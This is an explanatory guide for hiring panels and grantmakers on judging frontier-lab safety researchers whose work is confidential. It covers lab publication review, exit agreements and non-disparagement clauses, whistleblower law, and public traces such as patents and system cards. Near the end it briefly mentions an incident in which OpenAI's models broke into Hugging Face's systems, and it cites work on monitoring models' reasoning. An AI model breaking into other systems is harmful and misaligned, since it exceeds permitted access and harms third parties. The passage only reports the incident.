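# Assessing researchers whose frontier-lab work is unpublished or confidential

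## Why much frontier-lab research stays out of public view

A frontier lab, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, is a company that develops the most capable general AI models. These companies employ many of the people who work on AI safety, which means finding and preventing serious harm from such models. Some of that work is published in papers, but much of it isn't, and outsiders who later have to assess the researchers cannot read it.

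Two hypothetical applicants for the same senior post each spent four years on a safety team at a frontier lab, and each lists a single paper with a dozen co-authors. One did little in those four years, while the other designed tests that changed how the lab trained its models, but the lab kept the results private. Their applications look alike, and both will explain their short publication lists by saying the work is confidential.

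Evaluators, meaning anyone outside the lab who must judge the researcher, make different kinds of decisions. An employer decides whether to hire and at what level. A grantmaker decides whether to fund future work; OpenAI pledged $7.5 million to one such grantmaker, The Alignment Project, a global research fund (*Advancing independent research on AI alignment*). A fellowship panel fills places that last a few months; OpenAI (2026) scheduled its Safety Fellowship for September 14, 2026 to February 5, 2027. An academic committee decides on an appointment or a promotion, and probably relies most on the publication list. A mistake about a five-month fellowship does much less harm than a mistake about a permanent post, so the same limited evidence may be enough for one decision but not another.

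### Five reasons for a missing paper

Labs put research through publication review, an internal process for deciding whether, when and in what form staff may release it. A lot of work never reaches review because nobody writes it up. Someone runs an experiment, tells the team the result and moves on. OpenAI started an alignment blog partly for such material, which the opening post, *Hello World*, describes as "too early, too narrow, or too fast-moving for a full paper". A missing write-up is almost no evidence of quality, because the lab never judged whether the work was bad or good enough to guard. Of the explanations for unpublished work, this one also best fits a candidate who did little, since they may have had nothing to write up.

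Labs hold back other results because a competitor could use them. DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis told Albergotti (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress*, that commercial pressure stops companies from sharing some things as openly as before, which he thought a shame but understandable. When a lab withholds a result for this reason, someone inside has decided that it is worth protecting, and that counts in the researcher's favour. But the decision is evidence that the result is useful to a company that builds models, not that it is rigorous or important for safety. A lab that restricts a whole topic will also hold back its mediocre papers along with its good ones. Albergotti also heard from people at top labs that staff change companies so quickly that the labs might as well publish. If so, some of these results are fairly well known among rivals,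 even though the evaluator can't see them.

Labs also withhold results that would help someone do damage, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards or a method for drawing out its hacking ability. Safety teams routinely produce such results because they test models by attacking them. If a lab withheld an attack because it worked, the secrecy is a sign of technical skill. But a cautious reviewer at the lab may withhold work because of its subject alone, so an outsider can't tell from the secrecy whether the attack worked.

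Sometimes the model itself, rather than a paper about it, is the hazard. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported this fear among staff at both companies in November. Labs normally publish a system card, which describes a model's tests, risks and safeguards, when they release the model. A researcher who spent a year testing a model that is never released may therefore have no system card to cite.

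Labs may withhold findings that make them look bad. Researchers told the Financial Times that DeepMind held back work showing weaker performance by Google's own models, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*. This affects safety researchers more than most, because the lab hired them to find faults in its models, and their work is more valuable when the faults are worse. But a shoddy study with an unwelcome conclusion meets the same resistance, and a manager who blocks it can truthfully call it shoddy. The lab and the researcher will often give different accounts of such a case, and the evaluator won't have the paper to check them against.

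A good deal of research also goes into products instead of papers. In *Career Update* (2025), Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who moved from DeepMind to Anthropic, wrote that Anthropic publishes its safety work because it counts that work as research, but does not publish model training or product design, which it does not consider research. Carlini added that every company also needs people who build known good practice into its product, and that not everyone who works on security should be publishing. A method's use in a shipped product is some evidence in its favor, because the company trusted the method enough to rely on it.

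A safeguard in a released model may be the work of forty people, and the release does not show who did what. The evaluator therefore needs a contribution claim, which is a statement of what one person did on a project rather than what the project achieved. "I ran the tests that made us drop the first design" is a contribution claim that a colleague who was there could confirm or deny, whereas "Our filter blocks most requests for weapons advice" describes the project.

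In practice the reasons overlap, and a candidate may not know which one was decisive. According to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*, DeepMind blocked some papers about weaknesses in other companies' systems to avoid appearing hostile. An outsider who heard only that the lab had stopped a paper on security flaws would naturally assume the paper was dangerous. Candidates have some incentive not to correct that assumption, because having work withheld as too valuable or too dangerous is much more flattering than never having finished it. Assessors may want to ask which reason applied and how the candidate knows.

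### Publication review at Google DeepMind

The fullest public account of a lab's publication review concerns Google DeepMind. On April 1, 2025 the Financial Times reported that the lab had introduced tougher vetting and more bureaucracy, on the word of seven current and former research scientists. Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) carries the core of the story:

- "Strategic" papers on generative AI, the kind of AI that produces text, images or code, had to wait six months before release.
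- Researchers often had to convince several members of staff that a paper deserved publication, according to two people with knowledge of the process.
- The lab was most reluctant to share papers that competitors could exploit or that put Gemini, Google's own model, in a bad light, according to three former researchers.

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer architecture, which underlies large language models. One current researcher could not imagine the lab releasing that research today.

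ITdaily also reports that the lab refused some papers altogether, and that one unnamed researcher called being barred from publishing a "career killer". A bar does that much damage only if the people who hire and fund researchers keep judging them by their published papers.

DeepMind acknowledged that its policy had changed, according to ITdaily. It also said that it still publishes hundreds of papers a year, according to *Shifting Tides*, a summary of the same report on the blog joshuaberkowitz.us. A lab can publish hundreds of papers and still hold back the few dozen that matter most to its rivals. Outsiders don't know how many papers researchers submit for review, so they can't calculate how often the lab rejects them.

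Four weeks before the Financial Times story, Carlini had described much the same situation under a real name. Carlini joined Google Brain in 2018, before Google merged it into DeepMind, and wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder over several years. Carlini's publication record looked healthy from outside, but by Carlini's own account those papers came out only through a "willingness to just force my way through", whatever the rules said. A junior colleague with equally good results probably can't do that as a well-known researcher can, so a long list of papers from this period may partly reflect seniority and stubbornness.

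The six-month embargo can also be used to roughly check a candidate's story. It explains a paper's delay from spring to autumn, but not four years without publications, which would take outright refusals to allow publication or one of the other reasons.

The rules may have driven people away. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026), an August report for Fortune, gives figures from Zeki Data, a British data firm that tracked 20,900 people in research and advanced-engineering roles at ten companies. In 2022–23 DeepMind accounted for 49% of such hires across Europe, the Middle East and Africa, but by 2025–26 its share was down to 18.6%. Worldwide, about twelve people joined DeepMind for each one who left in the spring quarter of 2023, compared with only about two in the summer quarter of 2026. The ratio of arrivals to departures for 2025 was 22 to 1 at Anthropic,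 5.7 to 1 at OpenAI and 3 to 1 at Meta.

Zeki's founder, Tom Hurd, said that the decline coincided with the tighter publication rules, and the firm's researchers think the rules may have weakened one of the lab's main attractions. That link is not established. The figures compare only a start and an end point, so they do not show whether the fall came before or after the rules changed. Five current and former employees gave Nolan other explanations, including cash-heavy offers from rivals, falling morale and the appeal of pre-IPO shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Earlier that month, Fortune (2026) described missed deadlines for the Gemini 3.5 Pro model and a public fight between Google and its staff over defence contracts.

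Many people who left DeepMind joined companies that don't publish freely either. In the preceding twelve months, 25% of those who left went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. Safety researchers may be a partial exception. Carlini chose Anthropic partly because people there seemed to share Carlini's views on publishing security research, but admitted receiving special assurances that others might not get. An evaluator shouldn't take a move out of DeepMind in 2025 or 2026 as a sign that the lab was suppressing the candidate's papers unless the candidate has given publication as a reason for leaving.

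### Complaints at OpenAI and Meta

Miles Brundage spent more than six years at OpenAI, where he led policy research and advised leadership on readiness for artificial general intelligence. Brundage left in October 2024 and explained why in a public statement, *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*. According to Brundage, OpenAI had become so prominent, and so many people reviewed its output from so many angles, that it was hard to publish on every topic he cared about. He thought some limits were reasonable in industry and had helped write several versions of OpenAI's own policies, but "for me the constraints have become too much." His other reasons included a wish to be less biased and a sense of having done much of what the job allowed. Brundage described general constraints on publishing and did not accuse OpenAI of suppressing any particular finding. Fortune (2024) noted that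 he was not the first person at OpenAI to have trouble over research they wished to publish.

In December 2025, WIRED reported that OpenAI had grown more guarded about publishing research on the economic harm AI could do, and that at least two members of its economic research team had quit, a count Landymore attributes to four sources (*Closed Book*). One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities (Gizmodo, *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*). His farewell message described a tension between serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company (eWeek, *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*). OpenAI answered that it had only expanded the team's scope (CleanTechnica, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who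 Quit Argue*, 2025).

All four articles rely on the same WIRED investigation, so they don't independently confirm the complaint. Still, the complaint is specific, and one of the people behind it is named and now works elsewhere. An evaluator considering an applicant from that team could plausibly attribute a missing paper to the company's wish to avoid embarrassment, but still wouldn't know whether the paper was good.

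Meta had a similar quarrel in 2025. Its Fundamental AI Research lab (FAIR) had long released much of its work, but two people told Huang and Weinberg, in *A Meta Change on Publishing Research Causes a Stir*, that the lab now faced an additional review before publication. Yann LeCun, Meta's best-known AI scientist, considered stepping down that September, partly over a separate appointment, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun reportedly clashed with the company over new publication rules*. Heise online's *FAIR* quotes a Meta spokesperson who denied that the company had prevented researchers from publishing. The complaint and the denial could both be true, because an extra review can delay or discourage a paper without forbidding it.

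Publication review governs papers, but personal contracts can also restrict what researchers say in conversation. Wilkins (2026) reported in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that DeepMind staff in London were protesting in November 2026 against one such term, a ban on criticising the company.

### New outlets for safety work

Some labs now publish safety work that they used to keep internal. OpenAI's alignment blog publishes short technical notes by researchers from across the company. On September 16, 2026, the company went further by publishing *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which sets out a procedure for tracking, investigating and disclosing cases in which its models behave in unexpected or concerning ways. The same day, it published six reports of the kind that labs would once have kept private to avoid embarrassment. Fried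 and Sabin (2026) noted in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* that OpenAI was also introducing a new process for reporting safety issues internally.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each model release. Its first Risk Report goes further in analyzing catastrophic risks, and the company expects to publish another every three to six months. Anthropic says it also shares "some" of its research on emerging risks, such as AI that does AI research by itself, through two team blogs. In March 2026 it set up the Anthropic Institute, and it is hiring analysts there to pull together its research agenda and "broadcast our work to the world".

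According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators of their models may publish, because the companies fear exposing trade secrets (information that is valuable because others don't have it and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect). A month later, OpenAI began a pilot with assessors from four outside organisations working on its premises. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes terms for publication.

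The dates of these outlets matter to an evaluator. OpenAI's six reports cover behaviour the company observed in the six months before September 2026. They will not include similar work that a researcher did there in 2023 before leaving the following year, however good it was, but a colleague who did the same work in the summer of 2026 may have a public document to show.

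## What lab agreements stop researchers from saying

A researcher whose papers never got through publication review can still talk about the work within the limits of their contract. Staff at frontier labs normally sign a confidentiality agreement, or NDA, which forbids disclosing specified information. Some also agree to a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company even if the criticism reveals nothing confidential.

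People often use "NDA" for both confidentiality agreements and non-disparagement agreements. The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*, for example, uses the term for a ban on criticism. A candidate who says "I'm under an NDA" may mean either or both, and the evaluator needs to know which because they limit the evidence in different ways.

### Hidden work and skewed opinions

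An NDA prevents the candidate from saying what a test found or how a safeguard works, so the evaluator lacks that information. But it gives the candidate no reason to describe the lab more favorably than they otherwise would.

A non-disparagement clause skews the opinions an evaluator hears, because people who sign it can praise the lab but not criticise it. Suppose ten people have left a safety team, and six think the lab handled a dangerous test result well while four think it handled it badly. If all ten signed, an evaluator who asks them will hear six favourable accounts and four evasive answers. The clause also skews what signers say about managers and colleagues, if it covers them, and what referees say, if they signed it.

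An NDA and a non-disparagement clause both forbid someone from criticising a lab based on what they saw inside, but only the non-disparagement clause forbids criticism based on public information. Suppose an interviewer asks a candidate what is wrong with a system card published by their former lab. A candidate with only an NDA can answer from the published text. One with a non-disparagement clause may have to say that it looks fine, or say very little, and the interviewer may conclude that they lack judgment. The interviewer can avoid this problem by using a system card from a different lab.

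Lab agreements can also make it hard to interpret a researcher's answer to "Why did you leave?" Someone who resigned because the lab ignored their safety findings may be unable to say so. If they say only that they wanted a new challenge, an assessor can't tell from that answer whether they left over safety or were pushed out for poor work.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI's exit terms are the best documented, because the papers leaked. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from mid-2024 that drew replies from former staff, dates the practice to 2017 or earlier. OpenAI offered departing employees a "general release", which is normally lawyers' name for a waiver of legal claims, so even an employee who had read their contract closely might have expected nothing more. OpenAI's version also had signatories promise never to disparage the company and to keep its terms confidential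 "now and forever". Anyone who broke those promises would be liable for all the damages OpenAI might incur, without limit.

The pressure to sign came from the threat of losing equity. OpenAI paid many of its staff partly in units that entitled them to a share of its profits. Equity "vests" once an employee has earned it, and at most companies it then belongs to the employee for good. In its papers, OpenAI threatened to take away even the vested units of people who did not sign within sixty days. Those units were often worth millions of dollars.

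In two cases that Vox reviewed, the documents expired after seven days, which left little time to find a lawyer. One former employee declined to sign and took legal advice anyway. OpenAI then changed its threat, telling him it could stop him from selling his equity, according to the Vox passages quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*. OpenAI was a private company and controlled access to the occasional sales where staff could sell their equity, so this threat was nearly as serious as the first.

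Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left in the spring of 2024, also refused to sign. He had lost trust in the leadership's ability to handle artificial general intelligence responsibly. He said the equity at stake was about 85% of his family's net worth.

OpenAI's exit agreements became public in mid-May 2024, the week the company's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the safety researcher Jan Leike resigned. Outsiders were guessing at the reasons, and former employees were not talking. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the exit agreement barred former staff from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and that even acknowledging the agreement violated it.

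OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied on X on Saturday, May 18, that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would, that the provision should not have been in any document, and that he had not known about it. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. He may not have read everything he signed, but the documents make it harder to accept that he did not know. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reports that he and two other executives answered questions from staff at the company's weekly meeting the following Wednesday.

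A day later, on May 23, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested units whether or not they had signed, which covered people like Kokotajlo. It also dropped the nondisparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former staff from their existing promises "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024).

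### What the release left in place

In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the person who left. People usually get that promise by negotiating, so the exception probably applied mostly to senior staff and people who left after a dispute. There may be few of them, but they are likely to know more than most about how the company made its decisions.

The release emails also differed. OpenAI told some recipients that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which seems to cover the whole agreement. Another former employee, who had left when the company was still a non-profit and never had equity, was released only from the non-disparagement provision and the non-solicitation provision, which forbids recruiting former colleagues. This person wanted to announce the release, but noticed that they still had to keep the agreement secret. They asked OpenAI's HR department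 for permission to mention it, and got it. Others in the same position may have kept quiet.

It was also unclear whether the release was binding. One signatory, who later worked at the model-testing nonprofit METR, pointed out that the original agreement could be changed only in writing signed by both parties. An email from HR may not meet that requirement.

The ordinary confidentiality duties did not change. A researcher who accepted the release in full could now say that OpenAI had treated safety work badly, but still couldn't describe an unpublished experiment to prove it. Kokotajlo avoided making new promises on departure by refusing to sign, but he still had the duties he had taken on as an employee. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* reports that in June 2024 he was among a group of current and former staff who complained publicly that OpenAI put profit and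 growth first. A researcher who is free to make that complaint may still be unable to show a hiring panel any results.

The METR signatory thought that confidentiality held back more criticism of labs than the non-disparagement clause did. In their view, labs' informal power also mattered, since a lab can become less willing to collaborate or make life harder for a critic's friends who still work there. They also thought that many researchers hold back because they want to be seen as neutral experts rather than campaigners. If this is right, even a candidate with no non-disparagement clause may soften their criticism of a former lab. This is only one person's view, but their organisation depends on labs' cooperation, as do many organisations that hire safety researchers.

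The forum post was an attempt to find out who was still bound. Its list suggested that more than 500 people might have signed, but this figure counts former staff who could have received the papers, not known signatures. At the time, seven people had said publicly that the terms did not bind them, including some, like Kokotajlo, who had never signed. The method came from the "warrant canary", a company's public notice that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data, which it takes down if one arrives. The post invited former staff who were free to speak to say so. As more of them did, everyone else's silence became more noticeable.

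Inferring secret agreements from silence can work across a large group, but an evaluator who treats one candidate's silence as proof of such an agreement will often be wrong. The people who stayed silent would include some who never saw the post, some who dislike public statements, and some who had been released from their agreements but thought they couldn't mention it.

### Anthropic's severance terms

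In July 2024, six weeks after OpenAI's release, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish responded on the forum LessWrong to a user's allegation that Anthropic too had asked some employees to sign concealed non-disparagement agreements. He wrote that Anthropic had never tied such terms to vested equity, but had included them by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He said the company had been removing them since June 1.

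McCandlish also wrote that anyone who had signed was free to say so, and he regretted that some of the agreements had been unclear about this. This is the most useful part for an evaluator, because a former Anthropic employee can say whether they signed a non-disparagement clause, whereas OpenAI's agreements forbade signers to disclose this.

The promise not to enforce the old agreements covered only people who wanted to raise concerns about safety at Anthropic. A candidate's low opinion of a former manager, or of how the company assigns credit, may not count as a safety concern, so a careful candidate would probably not share it.

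Labs give people severance agreements only when they leave. Current employees can therefore honestly say that their contracts contain no such clause, without knowing what a colleague who left last year had to sign.

### Lifetime clauses at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind put the ban on criticism in its London employment contract, which many staff had to sign to get the job, according to Wilkins. The ban had no end date. The dispute over it became public on November 3, 2026, when the Washington Post reported on a contract it had reviewed and interviews with two current employees.

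Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who worked on using AI to run electricity grids more efficiently, resigned in October over Google's military contracts and its cloud deal with Israel. She then criticised the company in public despite the clause. In an interview for *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026), she said she had always been prepared to lose her job, but the risk of "being sued by Google is different". Her case led colleagues to check their own contracts, and dozens joined an internal discussion of what they found, according to *Google DeepMind* (Radar Digital, 2026). Nobody outside the company knows how many people the clause covers.

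Google replied that it does not apply the restriction to former employees, and an executive told UK staff the same. It has removed the post-employment part from contracts for new hires. International Business Times UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* (2026) reports that existing contracts have not changed and that staff want the clause removed from those too.

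Their worry is reasonable. A company's statement that it does not enforce a term protects researchers less than deleting the term would, because later managers can change their minds. English courts will sometimes hold a company to a promise that someone has relied on, but few researchers will want to be the test case. One employee told the Post that if the clause can't be enforced, its purpose must be to intimidate people.

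Google's assurance also covers only people who have left, and its new contracts remove only the restriction that continued after leaving. A researcher who interviews elsewhere while still working at DeepMind may therefore have to avoid criticizing Google until they resign. Evaluators meet many candidates at this stage. If an answer matters, they could ask again after the candidate has left, before a grant begins or a probation period ends.

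The three companies introduced their clauses at different points, which helps an evaluator guess what a candidate may have signed. OpenAI presented its clause when employees left and kept it secret, so a candidate who left before May 2024 may have signed something they can't mention. Anthropic mostly attached its clause to severance pay, so people who simply resigned are less likely to have signed it. DeepMind's clause came with the job, so a London researcher hired before autumn 2026 may well have signed it, however they left.

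### Paid leave and gaps in a CV

A non-compete clause bars someone from working for a rival for a period after they leave. Some DeepMind staff in the UK have clauses lasting up to a year, during which the company keeps paying their salary, according to Heise's *Google pays AI employees to do nothing for a year*. Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind researcher who became a vice-president of AI at Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week "in despair" about their notice periods and non-competes, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Google accused of paying employees to do nothing*.

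On a CV, a year of garden leave looks like a year in which the researcher produced nothing. Evaluators who count papers per year will underrate anyone who has had such leave, and others may suspect the researcher was dismissed. Evaluators can usually clear this up by asking for the last working day, the date the contract ended and the earliest possible start date. None of those dates reveals anything about the research.

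The length of the leave depends partly on how important the person was to the company and partly on their length of service, so a long leave is only weak evidence that DeepMind valued them. Because the field moves fast, someone who last saw a lab's internal methods twelve months ago may know much less about current practice than their job title suggests, and it is fair to ask what they have read and built since.

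California law makes almost all employee non-competes void, so a non-compete can easily explain a year's gap for someone from DeepMind's London office, but someone who worked in San Francisco needs a different explanation. A clause that bars work for rival companies may still allow work at a university or a small nonprofit, so a candidate who can't join Anthropic until next spring might be able to take up a fellowship now. The candidate should check the wording, including whether they are still formally employed, because an employee on paid leave may need the company's permission for other work.

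### Legal limits on these clauses

Several laws override private agreements to keep silent. They protect people who report wrongdoing, and each law specifies whom they may tell and for what purpose.

The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity under trade-secret law when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The immunity also covers trade secrets disclosed in a court filing made under seal. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, also prohibits companies from using confidentiality agreements to stop people from reporting possible securities violations to the agency.

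California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI developers from using contracts to block certain safety reports and from punishing employees who make them. It protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes many safety researchers. They must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the act, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The act defines this as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The report must go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate.

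In the UK, the Employment Rights Act 1996 voids any contract term that would prevent a worker from making a "protected disclosure". The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show wrongdoing of a listed kind, such as a crime, a breach of a legal duty or a danger to health and safety. Radar Digital notes that this protection continues after someone leaves but does not cover all public criticism. Protection is easiest to get for disclosures to the employer, a lawyer or an official regulator. Disclosures to anyone else, such as a journalist, must meet stricter conditions, including that the worker does not act for personal gain.

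These whistleblower protections don't cover what a candidate tells a selection panel. Suppose a researcher found that a lab had concealed a dangerous test result. Under SB 53 they might be free to tell the attorney general, but the list of permitted recipients doesn't include fellowship panels, grantmakers or prospective employers. In Britain, someone who revealed the result to win a post would also be denied protection because they disclosed it for personal gain. The evaluator could also get into trouble for receiving a trade secret.

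Evaluators should also avoid telling a candidate that a clause is probably unenforceable. The METR signatory had received legal advice that the whole OpenAI agreement was unlikely to be enforceable, but still thought that signing it had some effect. They wanted a reputation for keeping agreements so that labs would trust them with confidential information. An employer whose work depends on that trust should want its staff to keep their agreements too, and can count a candidate's discretion as a modest point in their favour.

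### Checking what binds a candidate

It is best to ask candidates in writing, before the first interview, what they are restricted from discussing, and to ask every candidate from a lab the same questions. Candidates then have time to find their agreements and, if they need to, ask a lawyer. An employer that can afford it might pay for an hour of that advice.

1. **Which agreements apply?** The candidate should look through the employment contract, any separate confidentiality agreement, the equity documents, anything signed on leaving and any later release. People forget what they signed, and the exit papers are often where the surprises are.
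2. **May the candidate disclose that they exist?** This has to be optional. A form can ask candidates to list "any restrictions you are free to mention", and state that a blank answer will not count against them. The evaluator should not follow up on a blank, since even "is there something you can't tell me?" may push an honest person towards a breach.
3. **What does the text cover?** The candidate can describe the scope in their own words, if the agreement allows that. The evaluator needs to know whether it restricts information, opinions or both, and whether it protects only the company or also its staff. There is no need to see the document, and asking for a copy could itself cause a breach.
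4. **When does it end?** A non-compete has an end date, but a duty to protect trade secrets usually lasts as long as they remain secret, and a ban on criticism may last for life. If the company has said that it won't enforce a term, it is worth asking whether the candidate has that in writing or has only read it in the news.

Readers of OpenAI's agreement disagreed about what its ban on "interference" covered. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* took it to forbid anything that might harm the company's business, whereas Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, thought it was meant only to stop people from taking OpenAI's business relationships. A candidate who reads a clause broadly will say less than one who reads it narrowly, regardless of the quality of their research.

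If a restriction blocks something important, the candidate can ask the lab for permission, as the former OpenAI employee did. A narrow request, such as "May I tell a prospective employer that I led the evaluation described in this section of the system card?", is probably more likely to be approved than "May I discuss my work?" A refusal, or no reply, is not evidence against the candidate.

A hypothetical researcher spent four years at DeepMind in London, left in January and applies for a job in September. She tells the evaluator that she has an NDA with no end date, a lifetime ban on criticising Google, and a non-compete that kept her on paid leave for eight months. The evaluator now has an explanation for the gap, drops the question about why she left, and gives little weight to her praise of DeepMind's safety culture, since she might not have been willing to criticise it. The evaluator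 can take her account of her own part in published work as seriously as anyone else's.

A second applicant, who left OpenAI in 2022, leaves the question about restrictions blank. He may have an agreement he can't mention, or he may have skipped the question. The evaluator writes "unknown" and asks him only questions he could safely answer in either case.

The questions below should be safe under the usual wording of each clause, but the candidate's own text takes priority.

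| Type of clause | Questions that remain safe to ask | Questions to avoid |
|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality agreement (NDA) | Which public papers, posts or system cards did you work on? What may you say about your own part? How would you approach this invented problem? | What did the unpublished tests find? How does the lab's safeguard work? |
| Non-disparagement clause | What do you want from your next job? What makes a safety team work well? What are the weaknesses of this system card from another lab? | Why did you leave? What was wrong with your team? Was your manager any good? |
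| Clause that forbids mentioning the agreement | Are there any restrictions you are free to mention? (Accept a blank.) | Did you sign anything when you left? Is there something you can't tell me? |
| Non-compete clause | When was your last working day? When could you start? Are you free to work for an organisation like ours? | Could you start early and keep it quiet? |
| Non-solicitation clause | Would you be comfortable joining a team where you know nobody? | Who else from your old team might join us? |

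## Finding the public record of internal work

Once an evaluator knows what a candidate can't discuss, the next step is to look for what the lab has already made public. Confidential projects often leave public traces, such as a name on a contributor list or patent, and reading these doesn't breach anyone's confidentiality agreement. The search also helps in the interview, because a candidate can usually talk about a published document even if most of the work behind it is secret.

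### Four claims in one CV line

Take an invented CV line: "Led the biosecurity tests that made the lab delay its new model." It makes four claims:

1. The project existed: the lab did test this model for biological risks.
2. The person worked on it.
3. The person did the stated part, which here means leading the tests rather than helping with them.
4. The part mattered: the lab delayed the model because of what the tests found.

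Each claim needs its own evidence. If the model's system card describes biological tests, that confirms the first claim but not the other three, though a long and impressive card can make the whole line seem confirmed. Public documents seldom settle the third claim, which is about the researcher's contribution. The fourth is usually the hardest to confirm, because good tests may change nothing and a lab may delay a model for several reasons at once.

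Some CV lines are too vague to check. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020) define a verifiable claim as one that could be false and that evidence can make more or less likely. They were writing about AI companies' promises, but the test works for CVs too. "Made major contributions to safety" fails it. Before spending time on a search, an evaluator can ask the candidate to replace such a line with one that passes, such as "wrote the code that scored the tests".

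### Running the search

The quickest way to start is to ask the candidate which public documents mention or depend on their work. Candidates know this best, but a cautious one may leave things out, so the evaluator should search as well.

1. Put the candidate's job dates beside the lab's model releases and reports. Documents often appear months after the work, so the search should cover about a year after the candidate left.
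2. Search each document for the surname, with and without accents, and check the footnotes and appendices, where many names appear.
3. Confirm each match with a second detail, such as an employer or a regular co-author, because common names produce false matches.
4. Look outside the lab's own site, in auditors' reports, patent databases, conference recordings and court records.
5. Save a dated copy of each page and note which of the four claims it supports. If nothing turns up, write "not found" rather than "false".

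An hour per candidate is probably enough for most posts, and every candidate should get the same hour.

### What each kind of trace proves

Papers from before and after the lab job are the best public evidence of quality, because the evaluator can read and judge them. They can also explain why the lab hired someone. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) discusses whether people can catch a model's misbehaviour by reading its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. It cites a 2022 paper by its first author, Tomek Korbak, as part of the evidence that some kinds of training make a model's language drift away from readable English. Korbak later joined OpenAI to work on the same subject. An old paper can mislead, though, because it shows only what someone could do then, and a good researcher may have spent the lab years managing people.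 A paper written after the job may owe a lot to new colleagues.

Patents are stronger evidence of a person's role than most author lists. US law requires an application to name the inventors, meaning the people who helped to conceive at least one of the inventions it claims. Someone who only built or tested the invention doesn't qualify. Published applications also help to date the work, but patent offices normally publish them 18 months after the first filing, so recent work may not appear yet. Examiners check whether an idea is new and non-obvious, and a company may patent a method it never uses, so a patent is weak evidence that the method works well. A lab also has to disclose an invention to patent it, so there will be no patent for a method it wants to keep secret.

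Company announcements can confirm that someone worked at a lab and sometimes give a job title. But the company chooses whom to name, often a manager, so announcements are poor evidence of who did the work. A recorded talk is more useful because the speaker's answers to audience questions can show how well they understand the subject. The speaker may still be presenting other people's results. For a talk about a company's investigation, such as OpenAI's presentation at the Black Hat security conference about a 2026 security incident, an evaluator should check the slides for credits before assuming that the speaker did the analysis.

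Outside auditors sometimes describe work inside a lab in more detail than the lab does. METR investigated the same incident, in which OpenAI's models broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) write that they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers "in some depth", and that one OpenAI researcher helped them examine about 18.8 million entries in a file store. Their account of how they worked doesn't name any of these researchers. If a candidate claimed to be the one who helped examine the entries, the report would confirm that the project existed and that somebody did that part, but only METR or OpenAI could say who it was. OpenAI was allowed to remove non-public information before publication, so assessors can't hold a missing name against anyone.

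Court filings can be useful because employees sometimes describe their duties and dates in sworn declarations, and lying in one is a crime. A complaint is much weaker evidence because it contains one side's allegations. Both sides also choose the internal emails that help their case. For US federal cases, the evaluator can search the courts' PACER system or the free CourtListener archive. Courts occasionally release sealed material by mistake, and an evaluator who finds any should stop reading and ask a lawyer.

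### Contributor lists compared

System cards and technical reports are where most confidential work surfaces, but labs credit their staff in very different ways.

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) is unusually informative about who did what, even though OpenAI declined to describe the model's size, hardware, training data or training method, citing competition and safety. At the end, it lists contributors under headings such as pretraining, alignment and deployment, and narrower ones such as "contamination investigations", meaning checks for test questions that had leaked into the training data. Some people also have titles, such as "system card co-lead".

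This list supports the first three claims for a person with a title, but for someone under a narrow heading it shows the area of work and not their share of it. The names are in alphabetical order, so their order doesn't indicate contribution, and someone listed under five headings could have been central or could have helped a little with each. OpenAI also thanked outside experts who had tested the model, adding that taking part did not mean endorsing its plans. Such an acknowledgement shows that someone took part, perhaps for only a few hours.

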